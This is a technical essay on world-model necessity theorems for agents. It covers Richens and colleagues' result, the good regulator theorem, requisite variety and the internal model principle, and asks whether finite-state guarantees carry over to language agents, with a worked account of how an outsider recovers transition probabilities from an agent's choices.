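# Finite state spaces in world-model necessity theorems, and whether their guarantees hold at the scale of language

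## Necessity theorems, and how large a language environment is

In the theory of artificial agents, a necessity theorem shows that any agent with a stated level of performance must contain some particular structure. Here that structure is a model of the agent's environment, meaning information about what is likely to follow from each action. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 is an early attempt at such a result, but recent versions are quantitative. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which succeeds often enough at enough goals must have a model of its environment, and gives an upper bound on that model's error. The proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning list the same work as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025).

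Their proof covers environments with finitely many states, where the agent can always return to a state it has left. Large language models, and the agents built from them, work in text. There are so many possible texts that the upper bound may no longer be informative, and it is unclear what counts as a "state". Both problems are easier to see after a case where neither arises.

### A robot with 20 states

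A *state* is one complete situation of the environment. For example, if a maintenance robot can stand in any of ten places in a factory, and the factory's one machine is either working or broken, the environment has 20 states. The set of all states is the state space S, and |S| is the number of states.

An *action* is something the robot can choose to do. This robot has five: move left, move right, repair, call out and wait. Actions can fail. If the robot chooses "repair" at the broken machine, the machine might have a 0.7 probability of working afterwards and a 0.3 probability of staying broken. Each of these numbers is a *transition probability*, the chance p that action a in state s leads to state s'. A full table for the factory has one entry for every combination of state, action and next state, which makes 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries, many of them zero.

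States, actions and transition probabilities together make up a *controlled Markov process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The process does not include a reward, so the robot's goal is specified separately.

For Richens and colleagues, a *goal* specifies target situations and whether to reach them now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can form chains of sub-goals that must be achieved in order. For example, a robot might have a chain of three: eventually stand at the broken machine and choose repair; at the next step, find it working; eventually stand in the engineer's office. The number of sub-goals is the *goal depth*, n. Goals can also offer alternatives. In an example from the paper, a robot must either fix a faulty machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.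 The depth is then that of the longest alternative. Alternatives are important to the theorem because they make the robot choose, and a competent robot's choice reveals which alternative is more likely to succeed.

A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action. Here the rule depends on both the history so far and the goal, so the same robot in the same place may turn left for one goal and right for another.

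The *failure rate*, δ, measures how far the robot falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal in some set, the robot must satisfy

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{robot}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{success} \mid \pi).$$

Suppose the best policy would achieve a certain goal 80% of the time. With δ = 0.25, the robot has to achieve it at least 60% of the time. The allowed shortfall is relative, so if the best policy achieves a goal only 1% of the time, the robot has to achieve it only 0.75% of the time. The condition applies to every goal in the set, so doing badly at one goal is enough to raise δ for the whole set.

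Richens and colleagues define a *world model* as an estimate $\hat p$ of each transition probability $p$, with a stated error bound $|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon$. For the factory, this is a table of 2,000 estimates. This definition is narrower than common usage. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that people apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. The definition also requires more than representing the current state. A robot that always detects whether the machine is broken, but has no estimate of how often repairs succeed, has no world model in this sense.

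### What the theorem claims, and what it assumes

If the robot has a low failure rate on all goals up to some depth, an outsider can estimate the table of transition probabilities by giving it a series of either-or goals and looking only at the actions it chooses. The guaranteed limit on the error shrinks as the goals get deeper and the failure rate falls. The outsider doesn't need to see inside the robot or know how it was trained.

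Richens and colleagues compare their recovery procedure with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a model and a policy. Their procedure covers the remaining case, deriving the model from a policy and its goals.

The result concerns information. The policy determines the table, so anyone who has the policy also has the table in encoded form. Richens and colleagues make no claim about whether the robot ever consults such a table when it plans. Their procedure is also meant to recover the environment's true probabilities, rather than any "beliefs" the robot may have about them.

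The proof rests on six assumptions:

- The environment is finite. It has a limited number of states and actions.
- It is communicating, which means that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. In the factory, a repaired machine must be able to break again. Otherwise the ten "broken" states vanish for good after the first successful repair.
- It is stationary: the probabilities stay the same over time, so the robot's tools do not wear out.
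- The agent observes the state fully. The robot always knows where it is and whether the machine works.
- There are at least two actions, since a robot with only one has no choices from which to learn anything.
- The policy is deterministic. The same history and goal always produce the same action.

The "communicating" condition requires only that the probability of getting from any state to any other be above zero. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, illustrates it with five states in a row and an action that moves the agent one place to the right with some probability $p_R$. Four such moves take the agent from one end to the other with probability $p_R^4$, which may be tiny but is still above zero. The goals in the proof also have no deadline.

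Some of the six assumptions are easier to drop than others. Cifuentes drops full observation and the deterministic policy, but his bounds are looser and require a failure rate below one half. He keeps the assumptions that the environment is finite and communicating, which both proofs use to ensure that an agent can return to the same state, with certainty, as many times as a goal requires. These two assumptions are also the ones that fit text least well.

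### How large text is

The same question arises if we replace the robot with an agent that reads and writes text, such as one that handles a firm's customer mail. If it succeeds at enough goals, must it contain a table of what follows from what?

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 ($10^5$) tokens, a string of 1,000 tokens, which is a couple of pages, has $(10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ possible values. By comparison, the factory had 20 states, and the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. A text of a million tokens has $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible values, but the difference between the two text lengths hardly matters because nobody could list the states in either case.

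*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) does this count for a real system. It treats a language model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens (the longest stretch of text the model can take in at once) as a process on a finite space of about $T^K$ states. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the table of transition probabilities has about $10^{9632}$ non-zero entries, while the training data held about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens. The training data therefore covered almost none of the transitions whose probabilities the model has to supply, so whatever the model does well must come from regularities that many entries share.

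Nearly all of those strings are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) gives a more reasonable estimate, in which only about b tokens can sensibly follow any given text, with b far smaller than T. The number of sensible contexts is then on the order of $T \cdot b^{K-1}$, and each has only about b likely successors. This is far fewer contexts, but still too many to be practical. For strings of 1,000 tokens and b = 10, about $10^{1004}$ remain. Even with b = 2, there would be more than $10^{305}$. The small number of successors may prove more useful than the reduced number of contexts, since it limits how many entries in each row of the table need attention.

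The set of actions is as unmanageable as the set of states if each action is a whole message or command. This is more natural than counting each token as an action, because the immediate result of writing a token is certain (the old text plus that token), so the step reveals nothing about the world. Uncertainty arises when something replies, such as when a customer answers or a program prints an error message.

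### What "the state" could be

So far the state has been the text. For an agent with access to mail, files and a browser, at least three things could be the state, and they violate different assumptions.

The *full token history* is everything the agent has read and written since the start. The agent has all of it on record, and it trivially satisfies the Markov condition because it leaves out no earlier information. In the training Zhu describes, the task, observations and actions form one sequence of tokens, and next-token prediction covers both choosing actions and forecasting the resulting observations. He adds that a model can predict plausible sequences without accurately predicting the effects of actions. But a history only grows, so the agent never returns to an earlier one, and there are infinitely many possible histories unless someone caps their length.

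Zekri and colleagues use the *current context window* as the state, which gives a finite space. Their smallest example has two tokens and a window of three, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The six shorter strings are *transient*, meaning the process passes through them while the window fills up and never comes back. The eight full strings can recur, because each new token pushes the oldest one out. But the Markov condition no longer holds, at least for an agent that deals with other people. A customer may remember a promise from three weeks ago that has dropped out of the agent's window, and her next message will depend on it.

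The *outside system* consists of the files, web pages, databases and people that the agent interacts with. The goals that users care about are outcomes in this system, such as a firm refunding a customer or a program running. It is also the closest counterpart of the factory. But the agent sees only parts of it, nobody has a list of its states, and many changes to it, such as sending a message, are permanent.

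| Candidate state | Finite? | Can the agent always return? | Does the agent see it? | Does the next state depend only on this one and the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full token history | Only with a cap on length | No | Yes | Yes |
| Current context window | Yes, about $T^K$ | Among full windows, if the agent may write any text | Yes | Not in general |
| Outside system | Depends on how finely one describes it | Often not | In part | Yes, if the description is complete |

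Each of the three has at least one problem in its row of the table. People can also easily mistake a neural network's internal summary of the history for a state. Zhu distinguishes this summary from the underlying state of the environment and warns that the two need not correspond one to one. A necessity theorem has to take its states from the environment, because taking them from the agent's summary would assume part of what the theorem is meant to prove.

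The choice also determines what goals can refer to. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment. His version holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real, hidden states. He points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An evaluation that scores a language agent only on its transcript sets goals about observations, so a perfect score doesn't necessarily mean the agent has any model of the files and people behind the transcript.

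### When a guarantee is true but vacuous

A theorem can hold in a very large environment but give no information about any agent there. This can happen in three ways.

A *trivial bound* is an error bound that a guess made without looking at the agent would also meet. Every transition probability lies between 0 and 1, so a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, and an error bound of 0.5 is therefore trivial. The bound that Richens and colleagues derive is trivial at goal depth 1, and they prove that no procedure could guarantee anything better for agents whose goals all concern the very next step.

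A theorem has an *unmet premise* when no real agent satisfies its performance condition. In the same paper, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which happen to be the factory's dimensions too. The agent failed completely at some goals at every depth and every amount of training they tried, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The recovery procedure still produced a table with a low average error, so an agent can have a good world model even when no theorem guarantees it.

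In the opposite case, an *empty premise*, every policy satisfies the performance condition, so satisfying it gives no information about the agent. With δ = 1, the robot has to achieve at least zero times the best possible success rate, which it can do without moving. The premise is also empty at any δ if no policy can achieve the goal, because the best possible rate is then zero. If the agent may act at random, satisfying the condition can be uninformative well before δ = 1. Cifuentes notes that on the either-or goals of the proof, an agent with δ = 1/2 can flip a fair coin between the two alternatives every time, so that its choices contain no information about the transition probability. This limits how far δ can be raised to let real agents meet the premise, because the proof already fails at δ = 1/2 for agents that may randomise.

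## What earlier theorems require of the number of states

The idea that good control requires a model is decades older than the theorem of Richens and colleagues, and some of the older results hold for any number of states, even infinitely many. But these more general results have weaker conclusions, stricter conditions, or both, and none of them gives a table of transition probabilities with an error bound.

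### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system, a regulator and an outcome. The system is in some state s, with probability p(s). The regulator picks a response r to that state, possibly at random, and the two together determine the outcome z. For example, the factory's machine is working or broken when a shift starts, the robot can repair it, smash it or wait, and the outcome is the machine's condition when the shift ends. (In this example, repairs always succeed.)

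Their measure of success is the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

which is 0 bits if one outcome is certain and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely. An optimal regulator is one that makes this number as small as possible.

The proof has two steps. First, all the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. If some led to outcome A and others to outcome B, the regulator could lower the entropy by picking the response that leads to the likelier outcome a little more often, so it wouldn't be optimal. Second, these responses are interchangeable, so we can keep one for each state and drop the others. The resulting "simplest" optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, so its response is a function of the state, r = h(s). Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

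This argument does not depend on the number of states. Conant and Ashby never state that their sets are finite, and their definition of regulation does not require linearity, continuity or a notion of distance. The proof does require two weaker conditions. First, the state in question must have a probability above zero, because otherwise changing the response to it leaves the entropy unchanged. The first step of the proof therefore fails on a continuous range, where each single state has probability zero. Second, the lowest achievable entropy must be finite. If every regulator leaves the outcome with infinite entropy, they are all optimal, and assuming that a regulator is optimal rules none of them out. A finite list of outcomes prevents this, however many states there are.

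The theorem has no error term, so a larger state space doesn't weaken its guarantee. But it doesn't cover regulators that are almost optimal. Suppose a regulator always produces the same outcome, except in one state that occurs one time in a million, where it produces either that outcome or another with equal probability. This raises the entropy from zero to about 0.00001 bits, and the theorem no longer applies. In text, almost every state is far rarer than one in a million.

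A more serious problem is that the theorem's conclusion is weak. A robot that chooses "repair" every shift always leaves the machine working, so the entropy is zero. Its constant response is still a function of the machine's state, so the robot counts as a model of the machine even though it ignores that state. A robot that smashes the machine every shift also counts, because entropy measures how predictable the outcome is, not how good it is. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, add that the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator, despite its title, because it excludes those that Conant and Ashby consider unnecessarily complex. Finally, the theorem concerns one response to one state and doesn't involve transition probabilities.

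### Requisite variety

An earlier result does depend on how many situations a regulator faces. According to the law of requisite variety, in Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his examples, a press photographer photographs twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance. The camera needs at least twenty settings to give all the negatives the same density and sharpness.

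*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference entry on the subject, puts this as a formula:

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K.$$

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's responses, and V(E) that of the results. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. If we measure variety in bits, each V is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities.

Suppose customers write to a firm with 1,024 kinds of problem (10 bits), and its mail agent has 64 standard replies (6 bits). Some reply has to serve at least 1,024/64 = 16 problems, and the law assumes that the same response to different disturbances produces different results. Without buffering, there are therefore at least 16 different results (4 bits of variety) where the firm wanted one. If buffering absorbs 1 bit, the minimum falls to 8.

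The logarithm makes enormous state spaces manageable. The $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens come to about 16,600 bits, or two kilobytes, and an agent that can write equally long replies has just as much variety. Ashby sets an exercise about whether an insect whose optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each carrying twenty bits per second, can defend itself against ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second. The nerve has enough capacity, because it carries 2,000 bits per second and the 1,024 possible combinations of dangers require only 10.

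However, the law requires only that an agent have enough different responses, not that it choose the right one for each disturbance. An agent that picks its replies at random could satisfy it. Learning what follows from what is much more demanding, as another of Ashby's exercises shows. He asks how many steps of observation it would take to study a machine with m inputs and n states completely. Each step reveals at most one entry of the machine's table, so the study takes at least m × n steps even if the machine is perfectly predictable. That minimum is 100 steps for a predictable version of the factory, but for text it is more than anyone could carry out.

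### Wentworth's repair

Virgo and colleagues credit John Baez and John Wentworth with noticing the gap between what the good regulator theorem proves and what its title claims. Wentworth also proposed a repair in 2021. It replaces entropy with expected utility, which rules out the smashing robot, and requires the regulator to store information.

The regulator receives information in two rounds. First it receives some data X about the system and stores a memory M based on X. Then it learns its task, Y, and has to respond using only M and Y. For example, the robot listens to the machine overnight and has to decide what to keep in a short note before a manager gives it a job in the morning.

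The data X imply certain probabilities for the state of the system, called the *posterior*. To keep the proof simple, Wentworth assumes that each X has a unique best strategy. If two nights' noises imply the same posterior, the robot faces the same decision problem after both, so the best strategy is the same.

He then assumes that the tasks are varied enough that whenever two posteriors differ, the best response differs for at least one task. If one night's noise implies a 30% chance that the machine is about to break, and another's implies 40%, there must be a job for which the robot should call the engineer at 40% but not at 30%. Since the robot's only information about the night is its note, an optimal robot's notes must differ whenever the posteriors do. If the note also contains no more information than necessary, it is the same whenever the posteriors are the same. The possible notes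 then match the possible posteriors one to one, so it is reasonable to call the note a model.

The proof implicitly gives each variable finitely many values, although Wentworth expects that taking limits would remove this restriction. The minimum memory and number of tasks depend on N, the number of different posteriors. The memory needs at least $\log_2 N$ bits. If each task offers two responses, there must also be at least $\log_2 N$ tasks, because each task can split the posteriors into only two groups. For the $10^{1004}$ sensible contexts estimated earlier, these minimums are about 3,300 bits and 3,300 tasks, even if every context implies a different posterior.

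This is the best case, though. If the posteriors are N different chances of a breakdown, each task of deciding whether to call the engineer splits them at only one threshold, so telling them all apart takes N − 1 tasks.

In Wentworth's theorem, the agent's memory holds information about whatever the "system" stands for. The system is normally the current state, but it could be an unknown table of transition probabilities, in which case the tasks would have to distinguish every possible table from every other. The theorem also requires the agent to be exactly optimal. If the agent confuses a 30% probability with a 40% one and performs only slightly worse as a result, the theorem gives no limit on how wrong its memory can be.

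### The internal model principle

Control engineers usually describe a system with real numbers, such as a temperature or a speed, so it has uncountably many states. Francis and Wonham's 1976 internal model principle still requires a controller for such a system to contain a model of the process that generates the signals the controller must track or cancel.

Suppose a room would settle at 5 °C without heating, and the target is 20 °C. One heater provides 9 degrees of warming for each degree the room is below the target. The room settles at 18.5 °C, where the error of 1.5 degrees produces the 13.5 degrees of warming needed to stay there. A stronger response would reduce the error but never remove it. Another heater gradually raises its output while the room is too cold and lowers it while the room is too warm. With this heater, the room can settle only at 20 °C, whatever the temperature outside.

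The second heater stores a number, its current output, which stays constant when the error is zero. The outside temperature is constant too, so the stored number follows the same rule as the signal it cancels and serves as the internal model of that signal. If the outside temperature rose and fell in a regular daily wave, perfect control would need an oscillator with a one-day period inside the controller. There are infinitely many such waves, but two numbers (size and timing) describe each one. The size of the model depends on how many numbers describe the signal, not on how many values those numbers can take.

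A heater preset to provide exactly 15 degrees of warming would also hold the room at 20 °C without any model, until the outside temperature changed. The principle excludes this heater by requiring that control remain perfect when the system's parameters change. Like Wentworth's varied tasks, this requirement rules out a fixed response that happens to suit one situation.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a version of the principle for plain sets, without assuming linearity. He takes the sets to be finite only for simplicity. The theorem requires that the whole system eventually settle into perfect tracking, and that during perfect tracking the controller's next state depend only on its current one. It also requires that different states of the outside world produce different sequences of controller states. If two outside states went with the same controller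 state, the controller would pass through the same sequence of states in both cases, which contradicts the last condition. So each outside state must have its own controller state, and the controller's states must follow one another in the same order as the outside world's.

The controller therefore needs at least as many states as the outside world. This takes little memory, since two kilobytes have about as many possible states as there are texts of 1,000 tokens. The other conditions are much harder to meet. The outside world has to be deterministic, and the controller must have no influence on it, which rules out a customer who reacts to what the agent writes. Wonham compares the outside world to an orchestra, and the controller and the equipment it controls to an attentive but passive audience.

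*Output Regulation Theory for Linear Systems with Infinite-Dimensional and Periodic Exosystems*, a thesis in control theory, extends the principle even to signals whose source has infinitely many dimensions, though its results still depend on the system being linear.

### Beliefs attributed by an observer

Virgo and colleagues remove almost all of these conditions. The agent and the environment can have any sets of states, and the agent needn't observe everything. The theorem requires only that time moves in steps and everything is deterministic. An observer chooses a "good set" of situations, and the agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the agent and environment stay in the good set forever.

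For example, a robot might look after an oil tank whose level can be any number between 0 and 1. An hour of waiting lowers the level by 0.4, and refilling sets it back to 1. The robot has no gauge and alternates between waiting and refilling. The tank will never be empty as long as the level is above 0.4 whenever the robot is about to wait.

An observer can therefore interpret the robot as having beliefs. When it is about to wait, it "believes" that the level is above 0.4, and when it is about to refill, it "believes" that the level is above 0. These beliefs are consistent over time, because any level above 0.4 will still be above 0 after an hour of waiting. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if it has such an interpretation. The robot has only two beliefs, even though the tank has infinitely many levels.

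The beliefs rule possibilities in or out without assigning them probabilities. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) develops a related interpretation, but its version requires the controller to fully observe the equipment it controls.

Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the model can be trivial. A doorstop regulates a door successfully, so an observer can interpret it as having a model of the door, but its one "belief" never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one would have beliefs that change with the evidence. The theorem covers both cases but doesn't measure how they differ.

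The observer also has to supply the description of the environment, whereas the recovery procedure of Richens and colleagues can produce transition probabilities that the observer did not already know. Virgo and colleagues don't think the extension to random environments is obvious, although allowing several possible next states without probabilities would be straightforward. The agent would then have to stay in the good set whatever happened, and few agents that deal with customers could do that.

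### What takes the place of finiteness

The linear version of the internal model principle can handle infinitely many states because they are all related. If n numbers describe the state, n well-chosen examples of how it changes determine how every other state changes. A general controlled Markov process has no such relations. The factory's table has 100 rows, one for each state and action, and knowing 99 of them gives no information about the last. A guarantee for text that does not rely on listing the states therefore needs some relation between the rows, as there is when the environment consists of separate variables that each depend on only a few others.

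Such a theorem also needs to tolerate mistakes, which the internal model principle does not. The heater that responds in proportion to the error has no internal model, yet if it provided 149 degrees of warming per degree of error, it would settle within 0.1 degrees of the target. A controller needs a model to eliminate the error entirely, but this heater can get arbitrarily close without one. The theorem of Richens and colleagues allows the agent to perform imperfectly, but its conclusion is only approximate.

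## How a transition probability is recovered from an agent's choices

The procedure in Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues recovers the transition probabilities one at a time. For each either-or goal, an outside observer needs to see only the agent's first action, because that action shows which alternative the agent has chosen.

### The either-or goal

Suppose the factory robot now has worse tools, so a repair succeeds with probability p = 0.3. The outsider doesn't know this number. The robot is standing in the engineer's office, and its goal is to do one of the following, where k is a number from 0 to 10:

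- Choose "repair" now, and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts to repair the broken machine.
- Choose "wait" now, and then succeed more than k times in ten attempts to repair the broken machine.

There is nothing to repair in the office, so the first action only commits the robot to one of the alternatives, both of which require the same ten repairs. In the general version, the agent first takes either action a or some other action b. It must then try action a in state s repeatedly, and whether it meets the goal depends on how often the next state is s'.

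Between attempts, the robot has to get back to a broken machine, which it can always do because the environment is finite and communicating and the goal has no deadline. Each attempt is therefore an independent trial with the same probability p, and the number of successes X in m attempts follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(X=r)=\binom{m}{r}p^r(1-p)^{m-r}.$$

The robot's best chance of achieving the first alternative is P(X ≤ k), and its best chance of achieving the second is P(X > k). It can't improve on these because it has no influence on whether a repair works. It also can't pursue both alternatives, since they start with different actions. If it starts with any other action, it is certain to fail.

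Each attempt adds two sub-goals: eventually stand at the broken machine and choose repair, and at the next step find the machine working (or still broken). The first action adds one more, so m attempts require a goal depth of n = 2m + 1. Ten attempts require a depth of 21. (Richens and colleagues write n for the number of attempts in their proof and for the depth in their theorem, so the two formulas look different.)

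### Finding the switch

The second alternative is more likely to succeed when k is small, and the first when k is large. The outsider looks for the value of k at which the robot switches.

| k | Best chance after "repair", P(X ≤ k) | Best chance after "wait", P(X > k) | First action of an optimal robot | First actions possible with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | wait | wait |
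| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | wait | wait |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | wait | either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | repair | either |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | repair | repair |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.047 | repair | repair |

An optimal robot switches at k = 3. The outsider divides this switching point, k*, by m and estimates p as k*/m = 3/10. The estimate is exactly right only by coincidence, since any p between about 0.26 and 0.35 would have led to the same switch. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median of X. The median differs from the mean, mp, by less than 1, so the estimate differs from p by less than 1/m.

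A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 has more freedom. Its chance of success has to be at least half the best possible chance, so it can choose "repair" only if

$$P(X\le k)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,P(X>k),$$

and it can choose "wait" only if the same condition holds with the two probabilities swapped. At k = 2 and k = 3 it may choose either. The switch can therefore fall at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The robot may also make mistakes after its first action, but these only lower its chance of success. The condition must hold however well or badly the robot carries out the repairs.

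A robot with a wrong estimate of p would not meet the performance condition. Suppose it acts as if repairs succeed half the time. It then switches at k = 5, so at k = 4 it still chooses "wait" and has at most a 15% chance of success, when it could have had 85%. Its failure rate is at least 0.82. Richens and colleagues point out that we could instead assume the robot acts nearly optimally according to its own model. The same procedure would then recover the robot's estimate of 0.5, with the same bound on the error.

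The outsider can find the switch among the eleven possible values of k with a binary search, which takes at most four questions. This works even if an imperfect robot's answers go back and forth, because the proof needs only one k at which the robot chooses "wait" and then "repair" at the next.

### The error bound

The bound follows from the robot's two choices on either side of the switch. It chose "repair" at k*, and P(X > k*) is 1 − P(X ≤ k*), so the condition above becomes

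$$P(X\le k^*)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

It chose "wait" at k* − 1, which in the same way gives

$$P(X\ge k^*)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

With δ = 0, both probabilities must be at least one half, so k* is a median of the distribution. With δ = 0.5, both must be at least one third. In either case, k* can't be far out in a tail.

To turn this into a distance, Richens and colleagues use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. It states that any random variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ has a probability of at most 1/(1 + t²) of being tσ or more above its mean. Here μ = mp and σ = √(mp(1−p)). If k* is tσ above the mean, then

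$$\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}\;\le\;P(X\ge k^*)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+t^2},$$

which simplifies to t² ≤ 1/(1−δ). The same argument works if k* is below the mean. So k* is at most σ/√(1−δ) away from mp. Dividing by m gives the error of the estimate, and substituting m = (n−1)/2 expresses it in terms of the goal depth:

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m(1-\delta)}}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

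For the robot with p = 0.3, ten attempts and δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.205, about twice the largest error that can occur. The outsider can't calculate the bound without knowing p, but p(1−p) is never more than 1/4, so the error is at most 0.224 whatever p is.

The factor 1 − δ is positive for any failure rate δ below 1, so deep enough goals can make the bound arbitrarily small. Even an agent that fails most of the time, relative to the best possible policy, must have an accurate model if it keeps the same failure rate on very deep goals.

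Cifuentes's version for agents that act at random needs a small change to the procedure. The outsider now has to know the probability of each first action and looks for the k at which "repair" becomes likelier than "wait". A robot that flips a coin between the two succeeds half the time at best, which is acceptable unless the better alternative has a chance above 1/(2(1−δ)). With δ = 0.2, this threshold is 0.625. At k = 2, the better alternative has a chance of only 0.617, so the robot may favour either action. A deterministic robot with the same failure rate has to choose "wait" there. With L = ln(2(1−δ)/(1−2δ)), Cifuentes proves the bound

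$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{m}}+\frac{2L}{3m}+\frac1m.$$

For p = 0.3, δ = 0.2 and 1,000 attempts, this is 0.022, compared with 0.016 for a deterministic agent. As δ approaches one half, L grows without limit.

### When the failure rate is small

The Chebyshev inequality holds for every distribution with a finite variance, so it gives a loose bound for the binomial. For an optimal agent, this bound on the error shrinks like 1/√m, although the true error is always below 1/m. Richens and colleagues therefore derive a second, approximate bound for small δ and large m, where the binomial distribution is close to normal.

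When δ is small, (1−δ)/(2−δ) is about 1/2 − δ/4. The switch can therefore be off the median by at most δ/4 in probability. Near the centre of a normal curve, this corresponds to about 0.63δ standard deviations. The fraction of successes, X/m, has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/m), so the robot's imperfection adds an error proportional to δ/√m. There are two other sources of error: k* has to be a whole number, and the binomial is not exactly normal. Each adds an error proportional to 1/m. Since n is about 2m, the total in terms of goal depth is

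$$|\hat p-p|\;\sim\;O\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt n}\right)+O\!\left(\frac1n\right).$$

With p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 attempts, the general bound is 0.015 and the approximate one is about 0.004. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the error in Theorem 1 as shrinking like 1/√n and concludes that the theorem relies on very deep goals. That is accurate for the general bound but too pessimistic for nearly optimal agents. But the approximation requires mp(1−p) to be large, so it doesn't apply to transitions that are rare compared with the number of attempts.

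### Transitions that never or always happen

The general bound is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, even for an imperfect agent and a limited number of attempts, because one of the alternatives is impossible in these cases. If repairs never work, "more than k successes" is impossible for every k. Any robot with δ < 1 must then choose "repair" from k = 0 onwards, so k* = 0 and the estimate is 0. If repairs always work, "at most k successes" is impossible until k = 10, so k* = 10 and the estimate is 1.

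The theorem guarantees an estimate of zero for an impossible transition, but the outsider can't conclude from an estimate of zero that a transition is impossible. An optimal robot also switches at k = 0 if repairs work 5% of the time, because ten failures in a row are then more likely than not. With ten attempts, the procedure rounds every probability below about 0.067 down to zero, even for an optimal robot.

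Exact recovery also depends on using k*/m as the estimate. Algorithm 1 in Richens and colleagues' paper instead starts at k = 1 and returns (k* − ½)/m, the estimate they use to derive the small-δ bound. With ten attempts, it returns 0.05 for a transition that never happens and 0.95 for one that always does.

### A procedure with simpler goals

The formal goals consist of sequences, so the goal "at most three successes in ten attempts" has to list all 176 sequences of successes and failures that satisfy it. This goal and its alternative, four or more successes, together contain all 1,024 possible sequences. For 100 attempts, there are about $10^{30}$ possible sequences.

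Richens and colleagues also give a second procedure, Algorithm 2, which needs only two sequences per goal. It first tests whether a single attempt is more likely to succeed or fail. If failure is more likely, the agent chooses between a run of k successes and a run of m failures, and the procedure raises k until the agent prefers the failures. If success is more likely, the two roles are swapped. As before, the agent's first action shows its choice.

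With p = 0.3, ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.028. One success has a probability of 0.3, two in a row 0.09, and three in a row 0.027. An optimal robot therefore switches at k = 3, which tells the outsider that p is between about 0.245 and 0.302. Algorithm 2 picks a value inside this range by solving

$$p^{\,k^*-1/2}=(1-p)^m,$$

which gives 0.276.

Richens and colleagues used this procedure in their experiment and say its error bounds are weaker, but do not derive them. Cifuentes later proved a bound for a similar procedure that also uses two sequences per goal. For an optimal agent, the error shrinks like (log m)/m, which is faster than the 1/√m of the general bound in Theorem 1. The rate is the same for agents with δ < ½, though the runs may need to be up to three times as long. Cifuentes assumes δ < ½ only to simplify the proof and expects the technique to work without it.

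The rate is faster because each extra success multiplies the probability of a run by 0.3. A robot with δ = 0.5 can therefore delay the switch by only one step, from k = 3 to k = 4, so the estimate is either 0.276 or 0.325. With the binomial goals, the same robot's estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, because P(X ≤ k) changes slowly near the median and the number of steps by which an imperfect agent can miss grows like √m.

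But Algorithm 2 is worse at measuring rare transitions. If repairs never work, the robot prefers ten failures to even one success, so k* = 1 and the estimate is 0.106. If the robot is optimal, the algorithm returns the same estimate for every p up to about 0.165. Cifuentes's version returns zero in these cases, which is correct for impossible transitions but still doesn't distinguish them from rare ones.

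The simpler goals, which use runs, are also much harder to achieve. Near the switch, even the better alternative has only about a 3% chance of success for ten attempts and about 3 × $10^{-16}$ for 100, whereas one of the binomial alternatives always has a chance of at least one half. The agent still has a well-defined failure rate on the simpler goals, but nobody could measure it by watching how often the agent succeeds.

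### Agents with only immediate goals

The general bound is trivial at goal depth 1, and no other procedure could do better for *myopic* agents, whose goals all concern the next state. Richens and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that even an optimal policy for such goals puts no limit on any single transition probability.

Suppose the robot is at the broken machine and its goal is to find the machine working at the next step. It only needs to identify "repair" as the action most likely to achieve this, so it makes the same choice whether repairs work 30% or 90% of the time.

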